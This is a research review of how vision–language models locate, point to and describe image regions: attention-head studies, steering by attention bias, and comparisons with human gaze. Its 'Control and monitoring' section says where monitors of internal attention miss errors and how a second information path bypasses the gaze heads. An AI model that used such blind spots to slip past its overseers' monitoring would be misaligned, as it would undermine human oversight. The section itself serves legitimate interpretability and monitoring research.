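A model could locate an object before recognizing it, or recognize it first. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared the two tasks in LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InternVL3.5-8B. They asked the models either to list the objects in a picture or to give a box around one of them. They kept only pictures in which the models stopped reporting the object once software had painted it out, to exclude cases where a model could answer "oven" just from seeing a kitchen.

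They first blocked all later tokens from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. Among the layers that mattered, blocking the earlier ones hurt both naming the object and predicting its box. Blocking the later ones still hurt box prediction but affected naming less, which suggests that the model identifies the object before locating it.

Activation patching gave a finer picture. For 50 images, they ran the model once with the object present and once with it painted out. They then copied one head's internal values from the first run into the second and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

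$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{without}} - P_{\mathrm{patched}}}{P_{\mathrm{without}} - P_{\mathrm{with}}}$$

*P* is perplexity, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. If perplexity is 9 without the object, 1 with it and 7 after patching a head, patching has closed a quarter of the gap, so the head's mediation fraction (MF) is 0.25. Most heads scored close to zero. The important ones were in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5-8B. Park, Choi and colleagues used a quite different method on the same InternVL model and found their top twenty heads in a similar range, layers 17 to 24.

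The ten heads most important for naming and the ten most important for locating overlapped by only one or two. Even so, zeroing the naming heads badly damaged localization. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that localization depends on the model first identifying the object.

The dependence looks real, but the order is less certain. If identification comes first, removing the localization heads should leave the model able to name the object, but the main head-removal test measured only localization. The two groups of heads also overlap more as they grow. The top fifty heads for each task had 15 to 20 in common, so removing one group also removes part of the other.

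The researchers also tested how the model sets the edges of the box. When they copied random tokens from inside the object into the ring of patches around it, the predicted box grew to match. They infer that the model draws the box around all the tokens that look like parts of the object, whatever their arrangement. Shuffling the tokens within the object left LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at 35.3%, which supports this inference. But it lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%, so the arrangement does matter in that model.

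### How far the choice of score decides the result

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested how much findings like these depend on how researchers pick the heads. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and strips of six pictures, and varied three things. The request either named an object ("Find the truck") or gave a position in the strip. They measured attention from the question's tokens, the prompt's last token or the answer's tokens. The pictures were comic panels or photographs.

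When the same data was split randomly in half, the two lists of the top hundred heads had 96 to 99 heads in common. Lists from comics and photographs shared a median of 84. Lists from different types of request shared 55, and lists made using different tokens that supplied the attention shared 49. Researchers therefore overstate their result if they claim to have found *the* visual heads of a model without saying how they looked for them.

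Kadir and Sonntag then tested which heads the model needs. They showed it a photograph, asked which of four things it contained, and blocked a hundred heads from attending to the image. They subtracted any effect of the same blocking on an unrelated photograph. Without blocking, the model gave the correct answer's letter a probability of 99.5%. Blocking heads chosen with a naming request and the question's tokens reduced this to about 88%. Blocking heads chosen from the answer's tokens reduced it only to 96–98%, and blocking heads chosen from the last prompt token had almost no effect.

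This is the reverse of what Park, Choi and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Recognizing what a photograph shows is identification, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that identification and localization rely on largely different heads. The form of the answer matters too. In the multiple-choice test, blocking the heads had its full effect when limited to the question and options, and no effect when limited to the last position, where the model chooses the letter. The model had apparently extracted the necessary information before it began to answer. A box, by contrast, takes several numbers, each of which depends on the location.

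Results on other models are mixed. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the masking test on five more models. When they selected heads using photographs and a naming request, heads from answer tokens mattered slightly or clearly more than heads from question tokens on three of the five. The advantage of answer tokens therefore holds for writing boxes with ten or twenty heads masked, but it isn't a general rule about where to measure attention.

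They also object that Park, Choi and colleagues compared the heads they selected with only one random draw of twenty, which can mislead if random sets vary a lot. Another team validated what it calls gaze heads with steering tests, which force heads to attend to a chosen region. Random sets do vary a lot in these tests, and at the usual steering strength, no set of selected heads steered Qwen3-VL-8B better than random sets from the same layers.

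Masking gives much steadier results. Kadir and Sonntag blocked 250 random sets of heads from the same layers, and every set had an effect close to zero. The effects of the two best selected sets were 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random sets' average. Blocking the hundred heads that attend most to the image in general had no effect, so general attention to the image doesn't explain the result.

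The central claim about visual retrieval heads holds up in this test. Across the eleven models, masking them left accuracy 56 to 84 points lower than masking random heads did, and chance in choosing the random heads is unlikely to explain such a gap in all eleven. Some doubt remains because zeroing a head also removes whatever it gathers from the text, and the random heads didn't have to come from the same layers. Blocking only the twenty heads' attention to the image while the model writes the box, and doing the same to many random sets of heads from matching layers, would show how much of the loss is visual.

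The broader claim that these heads handle visual reference in general has weaker support. The losses on question-answering tests show that the heads are useful well beyond boxes. But the models kept much of their accuracy on those tests, and Kadir and Sonntag's lists show that other requests involve other heads.

### Heads that point and heads that write

All the scores so far rest on attention weights, which show where a head gathers information but not what it passes on. A different team, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), measured both in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. Their task required a model to find the right picture among several. The prompt contained five or six photographs, separated by unrelated text, and asked, for example, which caption fitted the photograph with a zebra.

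They called a head a pointer if, at the word "zebra", it gave more attention to the zebra photograph than to any other. To find writers, for each head they trained a small network to pick the right photograph out of 1,200 from that head's output alone. The best pointer heads attended most to the correct photograph 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. The networks trained on the best writer heads picked the right photograph 47% to 60% of the time, compared with 8% to 10% for the typical head.

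Only 35 to 47 heads were among both the top hundred pointers and the top hundred writers. A head can attend to the zebra photograph but pass on little that would identify it, or pass on identifying information without attending much to the photograph itself. Removing the target photograph's direct contribution from heads that were writers but not top pointers lowered their scores by only about half. The rest of the score must have come through other tokens that had already picked up information about the photograph.

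Park, Yu and colleagues then zeroed up to thirty heads of each kind while four models processed yes-or-no questions about one picture among many. Zeroing heads on both lists hurt performance the most on average. Zeroing writer-only heads had about as little effect as zeroing random ones, so a network can extract information from a head's output that the model does not use. Zeroing pointer-only heads had a modest effect, except in InternVL3.5-8B, where in some settings it hurt as much as zeroing heads on both lists.

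This limits what we can conclude about individual visual retrieval heads. Park, Choi and colleagues selected these heads because they attend to the target, then removed twenty together. The model clearly relies on something in that group, but some of the twenty may attend to the target without contributing to the answer.

The two searches seem to agree on at least one head. In all four models that Park, Yu and colleagues studied, head 10 of layer 21 was the best at locating the right photograph. Its attention alone picked the right one out of ten in 79% to 84% of cases, compared with 57% for CLIP and 65% for SigLIP. The other search tested how well heads find an object within a single picture. If both teams number heads the same way, the same head ranks second among the visual retrieval heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and third among those of InternVL3.5-8B.

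## Redirecting the heads that follow the described region

Switching heads off shows what a model loses without them. A more demanding test is to redirect the heads' attention to another part of the picture and check whether the model then describes that part instead. Gandikota and Bau (2026) ran this test in *Gaze Heads* on six-panel comic strips, where it is easy to tell which panel an answer describes. They looked for heads whose attention follows the region the model is describing, and called them gaze heads.

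### The gaze score

Gandikota and Bau joined six panels side by side into one image and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel from the left, then in the second, and so on. For each question they recorded how much attention every head gave to every panel from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer began. Each head therefore gets a six-by-six table, with a row for each panel asked about and a column for each panel attended to. If a head follows the question, its large numbers lie on the diagonal. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

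$$G_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_h(k,k)$$

Here *A(k, j)* is the total attention weight that head *h* gives to the image tokens of panel *j* when the question is about panel *k*, averaged over 500 strips.

A head that always puts 0.6 of its weight on the panel in question scores 0.6, and one that puts only 0.02 there scores 0.02, even if it gives the other panels nothing. Gandikota and Bau wanted the second kind of head to score low, because a head that puts little weight on the image is unlikely to control what the model describes. The drawback is that a head that spreads 0.9 of its weight evenly over the six panels scores 0.15, even though the question doesn't affect where it attends. Most heads scored 0.05 or less, and the best scored above 0.5.

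The hundred highest-scoring heads sit mostly in layers 20 to 28, and Gandikota and Bau identified the same layers in a separate experiment. They computed the average change in the model's internal vectors when the prompt says to read the comic in reverse, then added that change to an ordinary run, one layer at a time. The model switched to the panel counted from the other end only when they added the change in layers 20 to 28.

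The heads also follow the model's description when no question names a panel. As the model describes a strip from left to right, their attention stays on the panel being described and moves to the next within a few tokens of the text moving on. When the prompt asks for the reverse order, their attention moves from right to left.

### Biasing the attention of a hundred heads

To find out whether these heads control the description or merely accompany it, Gandikota and Bau added a bias to their attention scores before the softmax:

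$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + b_j, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} +\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is in the chosen panel}\\ -\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is in another panel}\\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is a text token}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its weight to the chosen panel, 0.3 to the other panels and 0.5 to the text. Setting δ to 1 raises the chosen panel's share to 0.47 and lowers the text's to 0.43. With δ at 10, the chosen panel gets over 0.999. Gandikota and Bau used 10,000, which is effectively infinite. They describe attention to the text as untouched, but only the scores stay the same. Because the weights must sum to one, a head biased this strongly can no longer gather anything from the text.

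On 500 new strips, they then asked for the main action in the strip, without naming a panel, and steered the model to each panel in turn. A language model (Claude Sonnet) judged which panel each answer fitted best. With the top hundred heads redirected, the answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of the 3,000 trials, against 16.7% expected by chance. For one strip, the unsteered model answered that a cat discovers a treasure map. When steered to the third panel, it described a cat exploring underwater, and when steered to the sixth, a cat exploring space.

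Redirecting a hundred random heads from the later layers gave 14.6%. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the output turned to junk. This is unsurprising if the bias stops every head from attending to the question and the words already written.

The 83.1% figure is a best case, the highest value in each of three sweeps on the same strips. The sweeps varied the number of heads, the strength of the bias and the wording of the question. Five heads gave 36.0%, fifty gave 63.2% and two hundred gave 73.0%. Other wordings gave results as low as 64.7%.

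It is harder to say how far the result depends on these particular heads. Random heads drawn from the lower half of the gaze ranking, rather than from the later layers, reached 38.6%. In Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests, selected heads did no better than random ones. But Gandikota and Bau's random sets stayed below 16% at every size from five to two hundred heads, so one unlucky draw does not explain the gap between these and the gaze heads. Their scoring slightly favoured the gaze heads because it counted any answer nearly identical to the unsteered one as a failure, even if it fit the chosen panel. However, this would lower the score of a set of heads that does nothing by at most about 17 points, and the gap is 68, so the two teams' results remain hard to reconcile.

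Sets of heads chosen by other criteria also steer the model. A hundred localization heads, which have compact attention, reached 60.2%, and a hundred heads chosen for unusually high attention to the image reached 69.0%. The choice mattered more with only ten heads, where gaze heads reached 45.3%, localization heads 24.3%, and heads with high image attention 10.0%.

### Switching panels in mid-answer

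Gandikota and Bau also changed the chosen panel every 50 tokens while the model wrote a 300-token description. They used a scrambled order that never started with the first panel. The model usually finished its current description and moved to the new panel within a few tokens. It kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as if it were going from left to right, so the heads that steer the content do not seem to control the numbering.

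The order of the descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the schedule, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For a second judge, which saw all six stretches of text at once but not the schedule, the correlation was only 0.59, and 71.1% of the stretches matched the scheduled panel. Redirecting the heads mid-answer therefore does steer the description, but less tightly than the 0.87 correlation suggests. When random heads were redirected instead, the description followed the ordinary left-to-right order almost perfectly (0.98).

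Visitors to Gandikota and Bau's project page can steer the 2-billion-parameter model in a browser demonstration by moving a cursor over a strip. The demonstration redirects only ten attention heads.

### Photographs and small objects

The hundred heads found on comics evidently work on ordinary scenes too. Gandikota and Bau tested them on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. Because photographs have no panels, they biased the heads toward the annotated box around an object. They asked for the main object in "this part of the image" without saying which part. The model named the object in 76.5% of 23,452 cases, compared with 25.9% when they biased random heads.

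The success rate was 80.3% for large objects, 76.2% for medium ones and 61.7% for small ones. The last figure overstates how well the method handles small objects, because the test excluded boxes with an area under 750 pixels, which removed about four fifths of the small class. An image token in this model covers roughly 32 by 32 pixels, so even the small objects that remained fill only about one token, which gives the bias very little to act on.

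### Models in which steering failed

The same procedure worked in several model families but not all. The table gives each model's best result on the comic-strip question.

| Model | Image encoder | Heads redirected | Gaze heads (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | trained | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | trained | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | trained | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
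| Ovis1.5-8B | trained | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | trained | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

In the models where steering worked, the developers trained the image encoder together with the language model, while in the others they kept it frozen. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that a frozen encoder may produce image tokens too diffuse for a small set of heads to pick out one panel. Bunny and Ovis offer some support for this, because they use the same type of encoder, frozen in one and trained in the other. But the two models differ in many other ways, so testing the hypothesis would take two versions of one model that differ only in whether the encoder is frozen.

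The localization heads in LLaVA-1.5 and the visual retrieval heads that Park, Choi and colleagues found in LLaVA-NeXT count somewhat against this explanation, since the image tokens in these models must carry usable information about location. Perhaps the heads exist but redirecting them has less effect, or perhaps these models handle squashed comic strips poorly. A fixed-resolution model receives the six panels compressed into a square, which leaves LLaVA-1.5 four columns of tokens per panel. But InternVL3.5 has only two or three columns per panel, and steering worked there.

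### How the model forms a pointer

The comic experiment forces attention onto a panel. In an ordinary run, something has to determine which panel the heads attend to. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Qwen3-VL-8B with a simpler task. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and the question might be "What is the letter inside the star?"

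The researchers used activation patching on pairs of runs designed so that copying each kind of information would produce a different letter. In an invented example, panels 1 to 4 of the recipient run show a star, a heart, a circle and a square, containing K, M, R and V respectively. The question is which letter is in the star, so the correct answer is K. The donor run shows a circle, a square, a heart and a star, containing B, F, H and N, and the question is which letter is in the heart, which is in panel 3. The researchers copy part of the donor's internal state into the recipient. If that part holds the finished answer, the recipient outputs H. If it holds the request for the heart, the recipient outputs M, the letter in the recipient's heart. If it holds the donor's layout, in which the star is in panel 4, the recipient outputs V. If it holds only the location "panel 3", the recipient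 outputs R.

The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model produced the letter at the colon. Copying the colon's vector had almost no effect up to layer 20. Copying it in layers 23 to 29 usually produced the equivalent of R, and copying it from layer 30 onward usually produced the equivalent of H. The model therefore has a pointer, a representation of where the answer is, several layers before it has the letter.

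The pointer forms earlier in the prompt, at the word "star". Copying the outputs of 16 heads at that word, in layers 15 to 21, moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Gandikota and colleagues call them binding heads because they match the word to a place in the image. Queries carry the request and keys carry the layout, much as the attention formula would suggest. Copying the queries of eight heads transferred the request (M in the example) in 81.0% of cases, and letting eight heads use the donor's image keys transferred the layout (V) in 83.1%. But when the binding heads received the donor's image values, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases, so they pass on a location rather than a letter.

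The same binding heads worked, without a new search, when the question named a colour or asked for the letter next to a cat. Another 16 heads, called relay heads, carry the pointer from the shape word to the colon.

At the colon, the gaze heads use the pointer to gather the letter from the image. This time, the researchers looked for these heads by patching queries instead of measuring attention. Copying the queries of the best 32 heads moved the answer to the donor's panel in 74.0% of cases, while copying those of 32 random heads never did. Of the best 32, 23 were among the hundred gaze heads identified in the comics by measuring attention, but copying the queries of all hundred moved the answer in only 64.2% of cases.

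The set of heads that works depends on what the model has to extract. When the panels held small drawn objects instead of letters, copying the outputs of the same 32 heads transferred the object in only 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads that transferred it in 86.1%. For plain shapes, the original heads transferred the shape in 82.0% of cases, even when the two runs asked their questions in different languages. The answer always stayed in the recipient run's language. The heads pass on a concept, and other heads and later layers turn it into a German or French word.

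### Moving to the next panel

If several panels match ("What is the letter inside each heart?"), the model also has to track its position in the strip. After it writes a letter, the binding heads connect that letter to its panel, and the comma that follows holds a record of that position, which Gandikota and colleagues call a cursor.

The cursor could be a position ("done up to panel 4"), a count of answers, or a set of finished panels. To tell these apart, they took the comma's vector from a run that had answered from panels 2 and 4 and copied it into a run that had not yet written anything and had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. A count of two would skip the first two hearts and lead to panel 3, a set of finished panels would lead to panel 1, and a position would lead to panel 6. With the vector copied at layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, which is consistent with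 a position.

The model then chooses the nearest match after the cursor that it has not yet written. The team found no small set of heads that is responsible for this choice. The computation seems to be spread over layers 20 to 25, and the gaze heads act on its result. Blocking attention from the comma to the answer just written made the model write the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. On photographs, a similar block made it name the same object again in 79.6% of cases.

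### The second path

The pointer works through the gaze heads. When the researchers moved the pointer but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. However, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases when they blocked all 32 gaze heads from attending to the image.

The tokens between the word "star" and the colon already held the letter, so it could be copied from them to the colon. The researchers also searched for a backup set of heads at the colon, but found none that explained the result. Blocking only the intermediate tokens from attending to the image left 96.4% of answers correct, while also blocking the colon's direct path from the image left 2.6%. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) had earlier found that VLMs store general information about an image in the tokens of the question, so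 text tokens hold image content in other tasks too.

The gaze heads are also enough by themselves. When only they and the shape word could attend to the image, 95.1% of answers were correct. Using only one method would have been misleading, because masking suggests that these heads hardly matter and patching suggests that everything depends on them. Patching their queries stopped at 74.0%, and adding more heads, up to 256, did not help. The second path may be why, since the original letter was still available from the earlier tokens.

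### Control and monitoring

Someone who runs an open model can use the attention bias to make it describe a chosen region, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Because of the second path, the timing of the bias matters. In the main comic experiment, Gandikota and Bau applied the bias while the model processed the prompt as well as while it wrote, so it also limited what the question's tokens could gather through those heads. A bias applied only when the answer begins would not remove what those tokens had already gathered.

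The comic questions also never named a panel, so steering to a different panel did not conflict with the question. In the list task, which named a shape, Gandikota and colleagues pointed the gaze heads at panels that the model should not have used. The model's answer followed the steering in 88.2% of cases when the panel had the right shape and its letter had not yet been written, in 22.4% when the panel had the wrong shape, and in 0.6% when the model had already written its letter. Steering is much weaker when the request or the text so far rules out the new location.

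A monitor can use the model's internal state to predict what it will do next. By layer 20, a simple classifier trained on the comma's vector identified the next panel every time. Attention can also reveal some mistakes. On longer strips, the model sometimes skipped a matching panel. When it did, the gaze heads attended most to the correct panel in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 95.6% when the answer was right. A monitor that knew which panel should come next could flag these skips.

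A monitor that checked only the gaze heads would miss other errors. In a preliminary test with all 26 letters, most wrong answers were letters that appeared nowhere in the strip, such as O for Q. The hundred gaze heads from the comics were on the correct panel in 97.6% of those errors. If the monitor checked only at the moment of answering, it would also miss anything that arrived by the second path, so it would have to cover the earlier text tokens too. Both studies used mainly tidy strips and harmless questions, so they give no detection rate for manipulated images.

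All these interventions change scores or vectors inside the running model, which someone who supplies only a picture or a web page cannot do. An attacker might in principle compute an image that draws the gaze heads to one spot, but neither study tested this. The 83.1% figure measures what a model's operator can do and is not an attack success rate.

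## Model search compared with human search

Unless someone intervenes inside a model, only the request and the image direct its attention, so it would help to predict where a given request will direct it. Human vision is a natural comparison because psychologists have long studied how a task directs the eyes. In a study published in English in 1967, Alfred Yarbus had people look at the same painting under different instructions, such as estimating the ages of the people in it, remembering their clothes, or just viewing it. Their eye movements changed substantially with the instruction. If VLMs respond to goals as people do, records of human gaze should show roughly where a model will attend for a given goal.

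### Searching a photograph and just looking at it

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, against eye-tracking data for 4,887 photographs. Ten people had searched each photograph for an everyday object, such as a bottle or a sink, until they could say whether it was there. Ten others had looked at the same photograph for five seconds to prepare for a memory test, a task known as free viewing. The object was present in 2,474 of the photographs and absent from the other 2,413.

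The models received similar instructions. In the search prompt, Zhang told the model to point to the object if it was clearly visible, and otherwise to every place it would examine before deciding. In the free-viewing prompt, Zhang asked the model for the places it would naturally look at while memorizing the scene. Each model answered both prompts 20 times per photograph, and Zhang kept the top five points from each answer.

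To compare the points with the places where people's eyes had paused, Zhang turned both into priority maps. In theories of human vision, a priority map represents how strongly each part of a scene competes for the next look, given both what stands out and what the viewer wants. Zhang's version simply counts the points or pauses at each location, blurs the result and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The score is the Pearson correlation between the model's map *m* and the human map *h*:

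$$r = \frac{\sum_x (m_x-\bar m)(h_x-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (m_x-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (h_x-\bar h)^2}}$$

Here *x* runs over the locations in the picture, and a bar marks a map's average. A score of 1 means the two maps rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Model's instruction | People's task | Qwen, object present | Gemma, object present | Qwen, object absent | Gemma, object absent |
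|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Search | Free viewing | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Free viewing | Free viewing | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Free viewing | Search | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Both models matched people better when model and person had the same goal. The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, though. When the object is in the picture, people's eyes go straight to it, usually within two or three pauses, and the prompt tells the model to point at it. Any model that can locate a named object will therefore score well, even if it captures nothing about how people search.

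Photographs without the object are a stricter test because the model can match people only by pointing to where the object would plausibly be, which takes knowledge of how scenes are arranged. Each photograph showed a scene that could plausibly contain the object, such as a kitchen without a sink, so viewers couldn't rule the object out from the type of scene alone. Qwen's search points still had a correlation of 0.45 with human search, compared with 0.19 with free viewing.

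Giving Qwen the search goal improves its predictions of where people will search much more when the object is present than when it is absent. Switching from the free-viewing prompt to the search prompt raises the correlation with human search from 0.35 to 0.73 when the object is present, but only from 0.35 to 0.45 when it is absent. In the absent case, a map made without knowing the target is therefore already more than three quarters as good. One likely reason is that people tend to look near the centre of a picture in both tasks. The models' free-viewing points also favour the centre, but their search points don't, so part of the free-viewing map's correlation with human search comes from this shared tendency.

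Zhang also measured whether changing the goal shifts the model's map in the same direction as the human map. For each photograph, Zhang subtracted the free-viewing map from the search map, separately for the model and for people, and correlated the two differences. When the object was absent, the average correlation was 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma, and the correlation was positive for 92% and 87% of photographs, respectively. The goal usually moves the model's choices in the human direction, but exactly where they move is much less predictable.

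Models trained directly on eye movements give a rough idea of what scores are achievable. One trained on fixations from the same collection scored 0.68 for search with the object present, 0.54 with it absent and 0.59 for free viewing. Qwen beat it only when the object was present. DeepGaze II, which was also trained on human gaze but isn't told the goal, scored 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46 in the same conditions, so knowing the goal clearly helps with search. Zhang calls the VLMs competitive with such specialized models but says a more systematic comparison is needed.

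Qwen and Gemma may have been trained on these photographs, since their developers don't fully disclose the training data. This is probably a minor problem, because training on a photograph wouldn't by itself explain why two instructions produce different maps.

### Named locations and internal attention

All the scores so far are based on locations that the models wrote out. Zhang also measured where the models looked by making maps from their attention weights. For search, Zhang took the weights from the first mention of the object's name in the prompt to each image token, and subtracted the weights from the rest of the prompt. Zhang blanked out two corners that held attention sinks.

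These maps matched people less well. With the object present, Qwen's search attention correlated 0.53 with human search, and Gemma's 0.63. With the object absent, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.15. In those photographs, Qwen's attention under the *free-viewing* prompt correlated better with human search, at 0.29, than its search attention did. Qwen's internal attention to a missing object is therefore a poor guide to where people would look for it. Zhang reports that the matching goal gives the higher correlation here too, which is true if one fixes the model's map and compares the two human tasks.

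The choice of token may explain the low scores. In the box-drawing experiments of Park, Choi and colleagues, attention from the answer usually identified the important heads better than attention from the question. When the bottle is missing, the word "bottle" also has no image token to match. Qwen may infer that bottles belong near the plates only while it writes its reasoning, after the point at which Zhang measured. The choice of layers doesn't explain the scores, because Zhang had picked the layers that best matched human gaze on 54 other photographs.

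Its written reasoning is at least consistent with this. Given a photograph of a buffet table without a bottle, Qwen wrote early on that it saw no bottle, then considered the stacked plates, a black pole and the grass behind the table as possible locations. Zhang measured how close such reasoning was in meaning to the object's name and to words like "salient" and "striking". Reasoning under the search prompt was closer to the object's name, even with that name removed from the text, and reasoning under the free-viewing prompt was closer to the words for prominence. The second result is weak evidence because the free-viewing prompt referred to the places most likely to "draw your attention". Zhang also cautions that written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation.

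As the bottle example shows, Qwen often concluded that the object was missing and then listed where it could have been, whereas people look around to find out whether it is there. That may be why the models barely predicted the order of human search. Zhang compared the order of each model's five points with the order in which people's eyes moved, and subtracted the score that the same points got when shuffled. The resulting score was near zero in both models for search, and higher for free viewing. A ranked list of likely places therefore partly predicts where people search, but provides almost no information about the order in which they look.

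### Close to human gaze but insensitive to the task

Human-like attention and goal-directed attention need not go together. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small captioning models and compared their attention weights with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photographs. Twenty-two of the people described the whole scene, and the other 27 picked a person in it and said what that person was paying attention to.

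The four models paired each of two image encoders with each of two decoders, which write the captions. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention to relate patches of the image to one another. The decoders were an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, and a Transformer, the design behind modern language models. All four models were trained on the same images and captions.

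Individual viewers differ a lot, so the maps of two people doing the same task correlated at only 0.27 for one task and 0.25 for the other. Christian and colleagues treated this as the ceiling and reported each model's score as a percentage of it. They also correlated each model's maps for the two tasks to see how much its attention changed.

| Model | Match with gaze, person's attention (% of ceiling) | Match with gaze, whole scene (% of ceiling) | Similarity of the maps for the two tasks |
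|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 88.8 | 89.0 | 0.75 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81.3 | 82.5 | 0.77 |
| CNN and Transformer | 73.8 | 60.3 | 0.34 |
| ViT and Transformer | 56.6 | 46.8 | 0.35 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0.66 |

The models with LSTM decoders matched human gaze most closely but changed their attention less between tasks than people did. The models with Transformer decoders matched it less well and changed their attention far more than people did.

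The LSTM decoders did well even though they spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, while human gaze covered the equivalent of about 18 to 26. This is possible because rank correlation, the measure the study used, compares only the order of the values. An even share would be about 0.51% per patch, so a map that gives 0.52% to the patches people look at and 0.50% to the rest is nearly flat but still ranks the patches correctly.

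Much of the match also comes from people's tendency to look at the centre of a picture. A map of where people looked on average in the *other* photographs, which contains no information about the photograph being tested, reached 74% of the ceiling in the task about a person's attention and 94% in the whole-scene task. When Christian and colleagues controlled for this map, the best small model's scores fell from about 89% in both tasks to 68% and 54%. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger VLM they also tested, kept 78% and 89%, so some models do carry information about individual pictures. Zhang reports no comparison with a centre map, and some of the 0.48 for free viewing may also come from this tendency.

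To represent two tasks, Christian and colleagues compared each small captioning model with a version of it trained further on descriptions of people's attention. The models' attention therefore changed through extra training, whereas people changed their gaze in response to an instruction. The LSTM and Transformer decoders also differed in size and depth. The results are good evidence that a match with gaze doesn't imply sensitivity to the task, but they don't show how an ordinary VLM's attention would change with a new request.

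### Feature search, conjunction search and slope

Photographs contain many things that might attract attention at once, so psychologists use artificial displays to separate their effects. In feature search, the target differs from everything else in one simple property. For example, a red T among black Ts differs only in colour, and people find it almost immediately however many black Ts there are, an effect known as pop-out. In conjunction search, only a combination of properties identifies the target. A red T among red Ls and black Ts, for instance, shares its colour with the Ls and its shape with the other Ts.

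The number of items in the display is the set size, *N*. Researchers fit a straight line to the time that people need to answer:

$$T(N) = a + bN$$

The slope *b* is the time each extra item adds to the search. It is close to zero in feature search and positive in conjunction search. In a public dataset of human trials, conjunction search took 9.2 milliseconds more per item when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. Going from 4 items to 32 therefore adds about a quarter of a second with the target present and 0.7 seconds with it absent.

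The traditional explanation for the steeper slope is that people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. On average, they would check (*N* + 1)/2 items when the target is present and all *N* when it is absent. If each check takes *c* milliseconds, the slopes are *c*/2 and *c*, a ratio of 1 to 2. Real ratios vary (here it is about 1 to 2.8), and theories in which people process many items at once with limited capacity can also explain positive slopes. A positive slope therefore shows that extra items slow the search, but not that people check them one by one.

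People also prioritize some items over others when they search. In Guided Search, a leading theory by Jeremy Wolfe, the priority map combines what stands out, the features the person is looking for, the layout of the scene, past searches and the value of each item. Someone looking for a red T, for example, can mostly ignore the black letters.

### Pop-out in models

A VLM that answers immediately has no useful reaction time, but researchers can count its errors. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B which quarter of an image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ninety people did the same tasks, 30 on each, and saw each display for only 1.5 or 3 seconds so that they would make errors too.

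In one task, models had to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target had its own colour, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time regardless of the number of distractors. When all the digits had the same colour, or when the target had a unique combination of colour and shape, GPT-4o's accuracy fell as distractors were added. Claude showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a slight decline even when the target had its own colour, and Llama did poorly throughout. GPT-4o also found a clearly larger circle 83% of the time regardless of the number of circles, compared with 96% for people.

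Some similarities went beyond pop-out. Given shaded discs that looked like lit spheres, GPT-4o found the odd one out 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above. People show the same advantage, which psychologists attribute to living in a world where light usually comes from above. A model could have learned this regularity from photographs.

When the search got too hard, the models' answers depended partly on a bias towards certain locations. In the condition that combined colour and shape, GPT-4o chose the top right quarter of the image 48% of the time and Claude chose the bottom left 58% of the time, though the target appeared about equally often in each quarter. In such cases, the model's location bias predicts its answer better than the request does. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 examples of the same-coloured digits task largely removed its location bias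 in that task and improved its accuracy, even at set sizes larger than those in training. The fine-tuned model still didn't show pop-out, and the improvement carried over to finding a T among Ls but not to searches that combined colour and shape.

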